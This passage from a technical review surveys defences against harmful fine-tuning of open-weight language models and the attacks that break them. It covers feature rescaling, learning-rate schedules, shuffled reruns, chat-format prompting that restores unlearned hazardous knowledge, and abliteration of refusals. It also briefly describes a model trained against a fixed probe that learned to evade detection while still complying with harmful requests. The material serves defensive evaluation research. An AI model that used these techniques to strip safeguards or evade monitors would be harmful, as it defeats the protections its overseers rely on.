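| ViT | Country of a photo | 20.9 | 0.70 | 41.3 |

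(The digits row averages 90 pairs of tasks, so its ratio differs from the quotient of the two averages.)

On house prices, the next-best method reached a ratio of 93, and an earlier method designed for image generators reached 2. The new method succeeded on all 90 digit pairs, while directly minimizing the difference between the two condition numbers failed on 32.

The ratio makes the protection look larger than it is. The 356 for house prices combines a 19-fold rise in the harmful task's condition number with a 19-fold fall in the harmless task's, and only the rise affects the attacker. For ResNet18 and car models, the harmful condition number rose 2.4-fold, which by the bound means roughly 2.4 times as many steps, and an attacker could easily run that many. The defence also lowered ResNet18's ImageNet accuracy from 68.2% to 62.4%. The ViT results are better, since the harmful condition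 numbers rose 8- and 21-fold while ImageNet accuracy went up by about a point. But these figures come from samples of 100 images at a time, because the full calculation needed too much memory.

### Removing the delay

The attacker can rescale the features before running gradient descent. In the example with k = 1,000, multiplying the slow feature by √1,000, or about 31.6, raises its curvature to 1, and a single step then reaches the solution. With many features, the attacker can compute the Hessian H from the data and multiply the features by H^(−1/2). The new Hessian is then the identity matrix, which has a condition number of 1. Common optimizers such as Adam already do part of this rescaling, because they adjust the step size separately for each weight.

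The attacker can also skip gradient descent. Linear probing with squared error is an ordinary least-squares problem, and its solution has a formula:

w* = (θᵀ K_H θ)⁻¹ θᵀ X_Hᵀ Y.

The house-price task has 79 features, so the formula requires solving a system of 79 equations, which a laptop does in a fraction of a second. The result is also exactly as good as it would have been without the defence. If θ is invertible, then any weights v on the raw inputs have a counterpart, w = θ⁻¹v, that gives the same predictions from the immunized features. Zheng and colleagues point out that invertibility preserves performance on the harmless task. By the same algebra, it preserves performance on the harmful one. The defence rescales and mixes the information, but does not remove any of it. (An extreme condition number would eventually cause trouble with rounding errors, which is a different kind of protection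 and a fragile one.)

In a deep network, the attacker needs the features and can't simply go back to the raw pixels. But the last step, from features to answer, is still the same linear problem, so the same rescaling applies. Zheng and colleagues also changed only the last blocks of each network, so an attacker with the weights could attach a probe to an earlier layer that the defence never changed. The features there would probably be less useful, though how much less is an open question.

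None of this makes their experiments careless. In the convergence test on house prices, they chose the best possible step size at every iteration, so the delay they measured wasn't the result of a badly tuned attack. But the delay does depend on the attacker using plain gradient descent.

For some products, probing is a complete threat model. If a company sells access to the features its model computes but never releases the weights, customers can do little except train something on top of those features. *Probe-Me-Not* (Ding et al., 2025) presents EncoderLock, a defence against malicious probing of pretrained encoders, the networks that produce such features. Even in this setting, the attacker can rescale the features or solve for the probe's weights directly, so a fair test has to allow both. For an open-weight release, probing is one of the weakest attacks, because the attacker can also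 train the rest of the network.

### Why a large condition number is not enough

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) object in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* that the inequality above is only an upper bound on the remaining error. The actual error may fall fast even when the bound falls slowly, and this holds even if the attacker uses only gradient descent.

The two-direction example shows how this can happen. Let the loss be

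½ (w₁ − a)² + ½ × (1/1,000) × (w₂ − b)²,

with both weights starting at zero, so that κ = 1,000 whatever a and b are. If a = b = 1, the loss starts at 0.5005, and after one step of size 1 it is 0.0005. The second weight is still far from its target and needs thousands of steps to get there, but it hardly affects the loss, so the attacker doesn't care. Now let a = 0 and b = 31.6, which is what happens when the harmful task depends entirely on a feature that the defender has shrunk. The loss starts at 0.5 again, but each step removes only 0.2% of it, and cutting it to a tenth takes 1,151 steps. The condition number is the same in both cases. What differs is the gradient at the start, which has a length of about 1 in the fast case and about 0.03 in the slow one.

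Nguyen and colleagues turn this into a lower bound. Write g_t for the gap between the harmful loss after t steps and its minimum. For κ above 2 and a learning rate that is neither tiny nor so large that training diverges, their proof gives

g_(t+1) ≥ (1 − 1/κ)³ × g_t − c × ‖gradient at step t‖²,

where c is a positive number that grows with the learning rate. The bound guarantees a slow attack only if κ is large and the gradients are small. The proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss with a single minimum and an attacker who uses the whole dataset at every step. Fine-tuning a language model satisfies neither assumption, so the theorem motivates a method but guarantees nothing about one.

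During safety training, BECON takes a small trial step in the direction that would reduce the loss on harmful examples fastest, and penalizes the model according to how much that loss drops. This pushes the model towards a plateau, a region where harmful training makes little progress. A second part tries to raise the condition number of the Hessian. A language model's full Hessian is far too large to compute, so BECON splits each batch of harmful examples into small groups and uses the size of each group's gradient to approximate curvature. It then makes the largest of these gradients larger and the smallest smaller.

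In the main experiment, the attacker, a customer of a fine-tuning service, submitted 1,000 examples to train Llama-2-7B on school mathematics, with 200 harmful examples mixed in. Nguyen and colleagues then asked the tuned model 699 harmful questions, and a moderation model judged the answers.

| Defence | Answers judged unsafe | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.9% | 10.9% |
| Condition-number part only | 20.1% | 15.0% |
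| Plateau part only | 10.4% | 15.1% |
| Both (BECON) | 3.7% | 15.4% |

Here the condition number contributes little by itself and quite a lot in combination, though its contribution varies. When the customer's task was judging film reviews, the condition-number part alone cut the unsafe rate from 36.3% to 12.5%, almost as much as the full method did. On a small Qwen3 model trained on mathematics, the unsafe rate was lower with this part alone (3.1%) than with the plateau part added (4.8%). It is also unclear what this part does. Nguyen and colleagues confirmed that it raises an actual condition number, but only for one added LoRA module in a model with 0.6 billion parameters. When they adapted Zheng's original method to language models, it didn't reduce the unsafe rate at all.

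They also tested an attacker who holds the weights and fine-tunes Llama-2-7B with LoRA on harmful data alone. The table shows the share of answers judged unsafe after increasing numbers of passes over the data. Booster, RepNoise and TAR are earlier defences. Booster has a penalty much like BECON's plateau part but nothing that targets the condition number, while RepNoise and TAR were designed for open weights.

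| Defence | 5 passes | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.6% | 50.6% | 54.5% | 55.1% | 54.9% |
| RepNoise | 13.0% | 16.3% | 15.7% | 43.4% | 55.8% |
| Booster | 1.4% | 2.6% | 24.3% | 48.8% | 51.9% |
| BECON | 1.0% | 3.4% | 27.5% | 50.2% | 52.5% |

After 100 passes, all four defences have about the same unsafe rate. A larger learning rate gets the attacker to that level sooner. With five passes, BECON's unsafe rate was 1.0% at a learning rate of 0.00001 and 47.9% at 0.0001. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it, which makes it weak resistance in Rosati's sense. Booster did slightly better than BECON in most of these columns without any condition-number term, which is some evidence against the theory. In this setting, the plateau seems to account for most of the protection.

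Most of these figures come from a single training run, so the rankings may depend on the random seed. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated the 20-pass attack with three seeds, RepNoise's unsafe rate ranged from 15.7% to 44.4%, while BECON's stayed between 24.6% and 27.5%. In their full fine-tuning test, BECON held the rate below 6%, but the attacker had only 100 harmful examples and at most five passes. In a test of generalization, the customer of the fine-tuning service used the 100 harmful examples from Qi's 2023 study instead of the collection that BECON had trained on. The unsafe rate with BECON stayed at or below 3%, compared with 11% to 16% without a defence.

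BECON also lowered accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 76.3% to 71.7%, and the immunized model learned mathematics less well than the original (16.0% against 18.2%).

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati et al., 2026) examines this family of defences, which try to control how fast harmful training converges. According to Nguyen and colleagues' summary of the paper, defences that work only by reshaping singular values face fundamental limits. The least-squares example gives a simple reason to expect this in the linear case.

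### The probe as diagnostic

To test whether information is present in a layer, a researcher trains the probe to convergence, however many steps that takes and with whatever rescaling helps, then measures its accuracy on new examples. Accuracy well above chance shows that the layer contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Accuracy at chance doesn't show that the model lacks the information, which may be in another layer, require a non-linear probe, or become readable after the model is trained a little more.

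This matters most for unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge from a model. An unlearned model may answer questions badly and still carry the right answers in its activations. "The WMDP Benchmark" (2024), which introduced a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking, therefore used a probe to test its unlearning method, RMU. If a probe could pick out the right answers, RMU would only have stopped the model from giving them. A probe that does no better than guessing rules out this simple kind of concealment, but it doesn't show that an attacker who can change the weights would fail.

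A result from Nguyen's team shows how wide that gap can be, although it measures the model's own answers and not a probe's. The team applied another unlearning method, NPO, to Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. Zephyr then scored 26% on the WMDP biology questions, where guessing among four options gives 25%. After three passes of training on some of the material it was supposed to have forgotten, its accuracy recovered to 51%. In a separate comparison, accuracy reached 63% after 60 relearning samples. So little data could hardly have taught the model that much biology from scratch, which means most of the knowledge had probably survived the unlearning. With BECON's penalties added to the unlearning, accuracy after 60 samples was only 36%.

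A successful probe also needs careful interpretation. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in four pretrained models. He then applied each probe, unchanged, to two later models made from the same base. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base on 800,000 examples from its larger model R1. This is far more fine-tuning than most attackers would do.

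He scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one (0.5 is chance). The direction separating harmful from harmless requests rotated by 17° to 35° in the later models, but AUC on the original test set changed by at most 0.027. On a second set of prompts, from other sources, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. The DeepSeek fine-tuning also rotated the directions for 38 properties unrelated to safety by similar amounts. So a large change in a model's internal geometry does not by itself mean that the model has lost its representation of harm.

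A probe that still works also doesn't show that the model is still safe. It shows that the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, but not whether the model refuses the harmful ones. In this study, the probes worked even on pretrained models that had no safety training.

The probes may not detect harm itself. On prompts chosen so that alarming words appeared in both classes ("kill a process" as well as "kill a person"), they beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC. On the second set, their lead shrank to as little as 0.03 for some models, and they flagged 29% to 42% of prompts that sounded harmful but weren't. A tester who uses a probe to check what survives an attack should run a text-only classifier beside it, because the probe's result may reflect the prompts' vocabulary more than the model.

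### Safety trained through a probe

If a probe can detect harmfulness in a model's activations, a developer could try to use it for safety training. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes an attempt by researchers at ETH Zurich and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen. They started with a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct whose refusals they had removed by abliteration, which deletes the internal direction associated with refusal. They then trained a LoRA adapter, using no examples of refusals, to make a probe classify the activations behind the model's answers as harmless.

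With a fixed probe, the model learned to evade detection. All its activations, both harmful and harmless, shifted across the probe's boundary until the probe stopped flagging harmful ones, and the model still complied with harmful requests. Refitting the probe after every training step worked much better. The best version used 16 non-linear probes instead of a single linear one. On 40 harmful requests, its StrongREJECT score was 0.05, compared with 0.63 for the same set-up with fixed probes and 0.76 before training. This version of the model reinterpreted harmful requests as innocent ones, gave answers with nothing usable in them, or produced broken text, and it almost never refused outright.

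A fresh linear probe could still separate harmful from harmless answers in the trained model, with an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.89 in the starting model. The AUC was therefore nearly the same for a model that complied with most harmful requests and for one that complied with hardly any.

The new safety behaviour also withstood a second round of abliteration, which raised the harm score by only 0.04, compared with 0.67 for the original Llama 3 8B Instruct. This suggests that training through probes is the more robust method.

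Fine-tuning gave a very different result. The researchers trained both models with LoRA on 400 conversations, varied the share of harmful ones, and ran each attack three times. The table gives the average harm scores. (They used a newer judge model here, so the starting value differs slightly from the one above.)

| Model | Before | No harmful data | 20% harmful | 60% harmful | 100% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
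| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Trained through probes | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Seventy-five training steps on harmless conversations raised the probe-trained model's score from 0.09 to 0.83, while the ordinary model's score barely changed. When the training data included harmful examples, both models became unsafe, though the probe-trained one was somewhat less so. A tester who had tried only abliteration and harmful fine-tuning would have ranked the probe-trained model as safer, even though an honest user could have accidentally made it unsafe by fine-tuning it on harmless data.

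The researchers suggest, but did not test, that further fine-tuning may override the small LoRA update they merged into the abliterated model. The harm score after harmless fine-tuning is close to what it was before the probe training, which fits this explanation. But the two models differ in more than the use of probes. Llama 3 8B Instruct got its refusals from Meta's full safety training, on weights that nobody had abliterated. To separate these causes, someone would have to teach ordinary refusals to the same abliterated model, using an adapter of the same size, and then fine-tune it on the same harmless conversations.

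## What attacker does each defence assume?

BECON builds a small simulated attack into its loss function, the quantity that training minimizes, by taking a trial step towards harmful behaviour during safety training. Other immunization methods also have built-in attackers, some much stronger than others. Zloczower and colleagues sorted fifteen methods, twelve of them published since 2025, by how each represents the future attacker.

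### Two strategies and four loss functions

Twelve of the fifteen methods try to make harmful training ineffective, a strategy that Zloczower and colleagues call anchoring. The other three (CTRAP, SEAM and SDD) rely on self-destruction. They let harmful training succeed but try to make it ruin the model's general ability.

The formulas use three losses, each an average prediction error: L_s on refusals of harmful requests, L_c on ordinary tasks, and L_h on harmful answers. A low L_h means the model has learned to give harmful answers. Ordinary safety training minimizes L_align = L_s + L_c. The defences modify this objective in four ways, where θ is the model's weights and α, β and λ are constants that set the balance.

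| Attacker in the loss | Quantity to minimize | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| A bounded perturbation | max over δ in Δ of L_align(θ + δ) + λ L_c(θ) | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX, AntiDote |
| Someone who builds on harmful information in the model | L_align(θ) − β L_h(θ) + α R_purge(θ) | RepNoise, KT-IPA |
| A simulated attack | L_align(θ) + λ R(θ′), with θ′ = SimAttack(θ) | MLAC, TAR, Booster, Antibody, CTRAP, KT-IPA |
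| Someone who follows the harmful gradient | L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ) | SEAM, SDD |

Here δ is a disturbance to the weights or activations, and the developer trains against the most damaging one in an allowed set Δ. R_purge penalizes useful structure in the activations that harmful text produces. SimAttack fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data, and R penalizes whatever the developer doesn't want in that copy. L_couple links progress on harmful answers to worse performance on ordinary tasks.

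The categories are loose. KT-IPA belongs to two of them. LoX extends the weight change made by safety training, without any further training. AntiDote trains the model against LoRA patches that a second network generates, and Zloczower and colleagues treat the patches as a perturbation in one place and as a simulated attack in another.

### Disturbing the activations

In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) first fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B on data that included harmful examples, then ran the original safety examples through it again. The activations had shifted, and the shift grew with the share of harmful data. Fine-tuning adds a change ΔW to a weight matrix W, so a layer that used to turn an input x into Wx now produces Wx + ΔWx. Huang and colleagues suspected that this drift broke the model's refusals.

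Vaccine therefore trains the model to refuse even when its activations shift. Each training step has three parts:

1. Run a batch of safety examples and compute the gradient g_l of the loss with respect to the activations in each layer l.
2. Add to each layer the disturbance ε_l = ρ × g_l / ‖g‖, where g joins the gradients of all the layers. This is approximately the most harmful disturbance of total length ρ.
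3. Run the batch again with the disturbance in place, and update the weights to lower the loss.

The second run roughly doubles the time per step, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds on Llama-2-7B.

The attacker in this loss has no harmful data and never changes a weight; it can only push the activations by a distance ρ. In their test, Huang and colleagues used a more realistic attacker, a customer of a fine-tuning service who submits 1,000 examples, some harmful and the rest for classifying film reviews. The service trains on these with LoRA. The table shows how often a moderation model judged the answers to 500 harmful requests unsafe.

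| Harmful share of the data | Ordinary safety training | Vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.6% | 42.4% |
| 1% | 49.8% | 42.2% |
| 5% | 52.6% | 42.8% |
| 10% | 55.2% | 48.2% |
| 20% | 60.0% | 56.6% |

Vaccine's advantage was largest at 5% harmful data (9.8 points) and shrank to 3.4 points at 20%. Huang and colleagues reply that a provider could more easily spot a dataset with that much harmful material. This is a fair point for a fine-tuning service, but not for open weights. The rate of unsafe answers was also high throughout. The Vaccine model gave unsafe answers to 43.8% of the requests even before the customer's fine-tuning, so most of the remaining harm came from weak safety training rather than the attack.

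A developer can raise ρ to cover larger shifts. Raising it from 0.01 to 10 lowered the unsafe rate from 54.4% to 44.2%, but it also lowered accuracy on the film reviews from 94.4% to 89.0%.

### Removing what the attacker would build on

Vaccine leaves the harmful knowledge in the model and tries to keep the refusals in front of it. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, tried to remove the knowledge. Their method, RepNoise, minimizes

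L_stability + α × L_noise − β × L_h.

L_stability is the loss on harmless text and preserves the model's general ability. Subtracting L_h makes the model worse at predicting harmful answers. L_noise measures how far each layer's activations on harmful text are from random noise. If those activations were noise, they would carry no information about the text for an attacker to use.

The noise term matters because a model can fail to produce harmful answers while its inner layers still represent them well. To test this, Rosati and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7b-chat with harmful questions and answers from the public BeaverTails collection. They used three learning rates and either 1,000 or 10,000 examples. A classifier scored the model's answers for harmfulness from 0 to 1. The table shows the results at the lowest and highest learning rates.

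| Defence | Before attack | Lowest rate, 1,000 examples | Lowest rate, 10,000 | Highest rate, 1,000 | Highest rate, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Vaccine (ρ = 1) | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| RepNoise without the noise term | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

Vaccine helped against the weakest attack and made almost no difference to the others. RepNoise resisted all of them and barely changed the model's general ability (its MMLU score went from 0.46 to 0.45). RepNoise also had to change the earliest layers of the network. When Rosati and colleagues froze those layers during the defence, the weakest attack raised harmfulness to 0.73. Zheng's condition-number defence, by contrast, changed only the last blocks of its image classifiers.

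RepNoise assumes that the attacker's data resemble the defender's. It doesn't assume any particular training budget, because its loss contains no attack steps. In the main test, both sets of data came from BeaverTails. Rosati and colleagues then withheld five categories of harm, such as privacy violations and violence, from the defence and attacked with those. Harmfulness stayed at or below 0.14, while the undefended model reached 0.40 to 0.81. However, attacking with HEx-PHI, a different set of harmful questions from Qi's 2023 study, could break the defence. Immunizing the model against harmful questions also didn't protect it against training on toxic text.

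The attacker's budget also matters. Rosati and colleagues report that higher learning rates and more data can defeat RepNoise, and the highest learning rate in the table is less than three times the lowest. RepNoise also removed harmful content only partially from the model's activations. A linear probe for harmful content did worse on the RepNoise model than on the original, but the activations for harmful and harmless text remained partly separable.

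### Rehearsing the attack

A more direct approach is to run the attack during safety training and improve the model against it. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Destructing Models*, introduced this idea for language models with a method called MLAC, short for meta-learned adversarial censoring. (By Zloczower's definitions MLAC is an anchoring method, despite the paper's title.)

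Henderson and colleagues tested MLAC on short biographies of real people from the Bias in Bios dataset. They wanted the model to identify a person's profession but not the person's gender. At each training step, MLAC let a simulated adversary train a copy of the model on gender for up to 16 steps. It then updated the original weights to keep the adversary's loss high throughout those steps and the loss on professions low. They then tested the model against attackers who trained for up to 1,000 steps and had 50 trials each to find good settings. MLAC largely prevented the model from learning to identify gender and did not harm its ability to identify professions.

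The protection lasted about 60 times longer than the rehearsal against attackers who had tuned their settings. This is encouraging, but the experiment was small. It tested only text classification on BERT-tiny, a model with about 4 million parameters.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, adapted the idea to models that write text. Their method, TAR, begins with a model that already has some safeguard, such as refusal training or unlearning. It then repeats four steps:

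1. Choose an attack from a set of fine-tuning attacks and run it on a copy of the model.
2. Measure how much of the safeguard survives in the attacked copy, and compute the gradient that would improve it.
3. Apply that gradient to the original weights. This ignores how changing the original would alter the attack's path, which saves a great deal of computation.
4. Update the original weights to preserve performance on ordinary text and keep the activations there close to what they were.

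The measure in step 2 is crucial. MLAC maximizes the attacker's loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this on a language model, the model learned to make the loss spike in the first few steps of the attack, but the attacker quickly recovered. The model therefore did well on the training objective without becoming hard to attack. For hazardous knowledge, they switched to maximizing entropy, which pushes the attacked copy to spread its predictions over many tokens. After enough training, this blocked the simulated attacker throughout the attack. For refusals, they used a loss that makes the attacked copy prefer a refusal to a harmful answer.

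TAR assumes an attacker who has the weights and a reasonable computing budget, such as enough for 500 fine-tuning steps. Tamirisa and colleagues tested it against up to 26 such attacks, which varied in learning rate, optimizer, batch size and data. Many of these attacks were not used in training. TAR preserved its safeguards on hazardous knowledge far better than 12 other methods at similar levels of general ability.

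This is a much wider test than Vaccine or RepNoise had, though every attacker in it used fine-tuning. TAR's developers included some of the attacks because those attacks had broken earlier versions of the method. This makes the suite harder, but the developers were also improving TAR with those attacks in view, so the final score may somewhat overstate its robustness. They acknowledge that TAR's robustness varied against LoRA-style attacks and unfamiliar learning rates. Other researchers later retested TAR and RepNoise and got less favourable results for both.

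Simulating long attacks during training takes a lot of compute. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reimplemented TAR with 750 updates and simulated 4 to 16 attack steps for each. At 16 steps per update, that comes to 12,000 simulated steps. Simulating a 500-step attack once per update would take 375,000.

Some methods therefore simulate a single step. Booster takes one step of fixed length η along the harmful gradient g = ∇L_h and penalizes the resulting drop in L_h. For a small step,

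L_h(θ) − L_h(θ − η × g / ‖g‖) ≈ η × ‖g‖,

so Booster in effect penalizes steep harmful gradients. CTRAP also simulates one harmful step, but it trains the resulting model to answer ordinary dialogue with a fixed error token. The hope is that an attacker who goes in that direction will end up with a broken model.

### Making harmful training backfire

SEAM tries to produce the same kind of collapse without simulating an attack. It uses two gradients at the current weights, g_h for harmful answers and g_c for ordinary tasks. As Kuo and colleagues describe the method, each training step minimizes

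cos(g_h, g_c) − log L_h + λ × L_s.

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so minimizing it pushes them apart. The logarithm makes harmful answers harder to predict, and L_s trains refusals. Unlike Zloczower's general formula, SEAM has no separate loss on ordinary tasks. It relies on the refusal training to preserve the model's usefulness, because its developers found that this kept representations of harmful prompts more stable.

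Now suppose an attacker takes a small step of size η down the harmful gradient. The loss on ordinary tasks changes by about

−η × ‖g_h‖ × ‖g_c‖ × cos(g_h, g_c).

With η = 0.1, gradient lengths of 2 and 1, and a cosine of −0.5, the harmful loss falls by 0.4 and the loss on ordinary tasks rises by 0.1, so the attacker makes progress but also makes the model worse at ordinary tasks.

SEAM assumes an attacker who trains only on harmful data and takes a step small enough for this approximation to hold. The usual test is a full run of supervised fine-tuning on harmful examples. The run starts at the weights where SEAM has set the angle between the two gradients, but both gradients change as the weights move, and nothing in the loss controls the angle after that. Mixing in ordinary data also weakens the trap, because some small step lowers both losses unless the two gradients point in exactly opposite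 directions. An attacker who uses no gradients, as in the abliteration tests that Kuo and colleagues ran on SEAM and TAR, never sets off the trap.

SDD attempts a similar coupling through its training data, which teaches the model to answer harmful requests with fluent text about something else. An attacker must undo this training to get harmful answers, and SDD is designed so that undoing it damages the model's general ability to follow instructions.

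### Where the protection might end

Zloczower and colleagues predict that a defence which resists an attack early in training will resist it less as training continues. They reason that each loss controls the model's behaviour only under certain conditions, and that the attacker can move outside those conditions.

| Method | What its training covers | How an attacker can leave it |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | Activation shifts up to length ρ | Change the weights enough to cause larger shifts |
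| RepNoise | Activations on the defender's harmful text, at the released weights | Use different harmful text, or train until useful features form again |
| TAR | Paths that the simulated attacks take | Train for longer or with different settings |
| SEAM | The angle between two gradients, at the released weights | Move far enough for the angle to change |

A simple calculation shows what a bounded defence could guarantee at best. Suppose that a model stays safe at every set of weights within a distance r of the released ones. Suppose also that the attacker uses plain gradient descent with learning rate η and gradients no longer than G. Each step then covers at most η × G, so the attacker needs at least

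r / (η × G)

steps to get out. With r = 1 and G = 1, a learning rate of 0.001 means at least 1,000 steps, and a rate of 0.01 means at least 100. The developer chooses r before release, but the attacker chooses η and the number of steps afterwards. Real defences don't offer even this much certainty, because they only approximate the worst disturbance within the boundary.

This argument concerns how the defences are designed and does not prove that every such defence fails. The calculation gives the earliest point at which the attacker can leave the protected region, but not how the model will behave outside it. The model may become harmful there, lose its general ability, or keep refusing for a long time. The prediction is also hard to refute, because if a defence survives a long attack, anyone can claim that the attack should have been longer.

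Zloczower and colleagues kept attacking six of the fifteen methods, including Vaccine but not RepNoise, TAR or SEAM, and found that harmfulness had risen by the end of all 72 runs. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar pattern in RepNoise's limitations and in the shrinking benefit of methods like Vaccine as the share of harmful data grows. It suggests that defences built in before release may share limits against adaptive attackers, who choose their method after studying the defence.

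### The case for training against a limited attacker

Developers can only train against a limited attacker, because simulated attacks and training sets are finite. All machine learning has this limit, but a model trained on a limited set of photographs can still recognize new ones. Similarly, a model trained to resist 16 steps of an attack might resist 1,000, as MLAC did on a small scale. RepNoise resisted categories of harm that its developers had withheld from training, and TAR resisted many attacks it had not trained against. A defender can fairly say that the size of the simulated attacker doesn't reliably show how far the protection extends, and that only experiments can determine that.

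A defence can also be useful without lasting forever. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* allows for weak resistance, in which the attack eventually works but requires more resources than the attacker has. Tamirisa and colleagues similarly exclude attackers who would spend a significant fraction of the computing power used in pretraining.

The range between 500 fine-tuning steps and the cost of pretraining a model is wide. OpenAI's team, for instance, assumed a budget of millions of dollars when it attacked gpt-oss. A test that stops at 500 steps can't show whether weak resistance is worth having, because that depends on how many plausible attackers fall within this range.

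A developer can only show that protection generalizes beyond the simulated attacker by testing against attackers who differ from it in ways that matter. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* recommends that developers design such attacks themselves, using full knowledge of the defence, and disclose the conditions under which it breaks. For a defence that relies on gradient descent being slow, the paper suggests attacking with Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the loss to take better steps.

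## Why can a test against one adversary overstate protection?

Researchers who work on image classifiers learned from their mistakes to attack each defence with full knowledge of how it works. They were defending against adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. An attacker usually finds these alterations by computing the gradient of the classifier's error with respect to the pixels, then adjusting the pixels in the direction that raises the error.

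A defence can block this search without making the classifier more robust. Suppose a developer adds a step that rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the usual attack fails. The adversarial examples still exist, though, and an attacker who knows about the rounding can compute a gradient that ignores it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes this kind of failure. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) covers attacks built for the particular defence under test.

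In December 2024, Carlini and several of the people behind the 2023 fine-tuning demonstration applied the same thinking to open-weight language models. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) retested two defences, RepNoise and TAR, chosen because each developer team had stated a threat model and the conditions under which its defence would fail. The retests stayed within those threat models, so every attack was a form of fine-tuning.

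### Retesting RepNoise and TAR

The smallest change was to the order of the training examples. Fine-tuning normally shuffles its data, so two runs with identical settings produce slightly different models. The RepNoise code had shuffling switched off, so each attack always gave the same result. Qi and colleagues switched it on and ran each attack five times. At the two higher learning rates, the most harmful of the five models was almost as harmful as an undefended model after the same attack. RepNoise's developers had reported that the defended model resisted these attacks. Their figures were accurate and fell within the range of the five new runs, but the order of examples they used happened to favour the defence.

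TAR had the same problem. It lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on the WMDP biology questions from about 71% to about 25%, which is chance level. Qi and colleagues reran three of the attacks TAR's developers had tested, with shuffling and five runs of each. The developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third raised the score to about 45%. In the reruns, the best run of every attack exceeded 60%.

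A single run is weak evidence because an attacker can try again. If an attack succeeds one time in five, a tester who runs it once has an 80% chance of seeing it fail. An attacker who runs it five times has a 67% chance of at least one success, and ten runs raise the chance to 89%.

The software used to run the attack also affected the results. The RepNoise code treated padding, the filler tokens that bring texts to equal length, as text for the attacker's model to learn, which wasted part of the training. In the conference version of their paper, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) instead used a standard Hugging Face training program that trained the model only on the answers. The attacks then more consistently made the RepNoise model as harmful as the undefended one. Qi, Wei and colleagues also found that 75.3% of RepNoise's test questions appeared in the data for both the defence and the attack,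 so the original test could show little about how the defence handled new questions.

The most informative change was to the learning-rate schedule in the attack on TAR, because it suggested how the defence worked. In the attacks that had failed, the gradients in the first few steps were enormous, and Qi and colleagues suspected that the resulting weight changes broke the model. They therefore kept the early steps small for longer and let the learning rate decline afterwards. The spike in the loss largely disappeared, and the attack now recovered most of the biology score every time, with almost the same amount of compute. This looks like another case of obfuscated gradients, in which TAR made the attacker's first steps unusable but left the knowledge in place.

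They also tested whether the knowledge was still there by fine-tuning on data that shouldn't have restored it. For RepNoise they used 100 harmless examples, and the model largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions. So few harmless examples can't have taught a 7-billion-parameter model to do that. For TAR they used biology text that the defence was supposed to let the model remember, and the WMDP score largely recovered. This result is a little less clear, since ordinary biology text might teach a model some of the knowledge that WMDP tests.

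An adversary could get past the first released version of TAR without any training. WMDP's standard procedure gives the model each question as plain text and checks which of the four answer letters the model rates most probable. When Qi and colleagues instead put the questions in Llama 3's usual chat format and read the whole answer, accuracy rose from about 25% to more than 45%. Under the standard procedure, just adding the marker that normally opens a text raised accuracy from 24.0% to 39.8%.

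TAR's developers released a second version after the first was retested, and asked for results on it too. They explained that the ordinary text they used to preserve the first version's abilities had contained many biology-related examples. Changing the format no longer raised the second version's score, but both versions had side effects that the original evaluation had missed. All figures in the table are percentages.

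| Test | Original model | TAR, version 1 | TAR, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| Harmful answers (HEx-PHI) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |
| Harmful answers (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |

The second version also often produced nonsense when asked harmless questions such as what microbiology is. Removing one kind of dangerous knowledge with TAR also weakened the model's refusals of other harmful requests. A tester who looked only at WMDP and MMLU would have missed both problems and seen a large gain in safety with a ten-point drop on MMLU.

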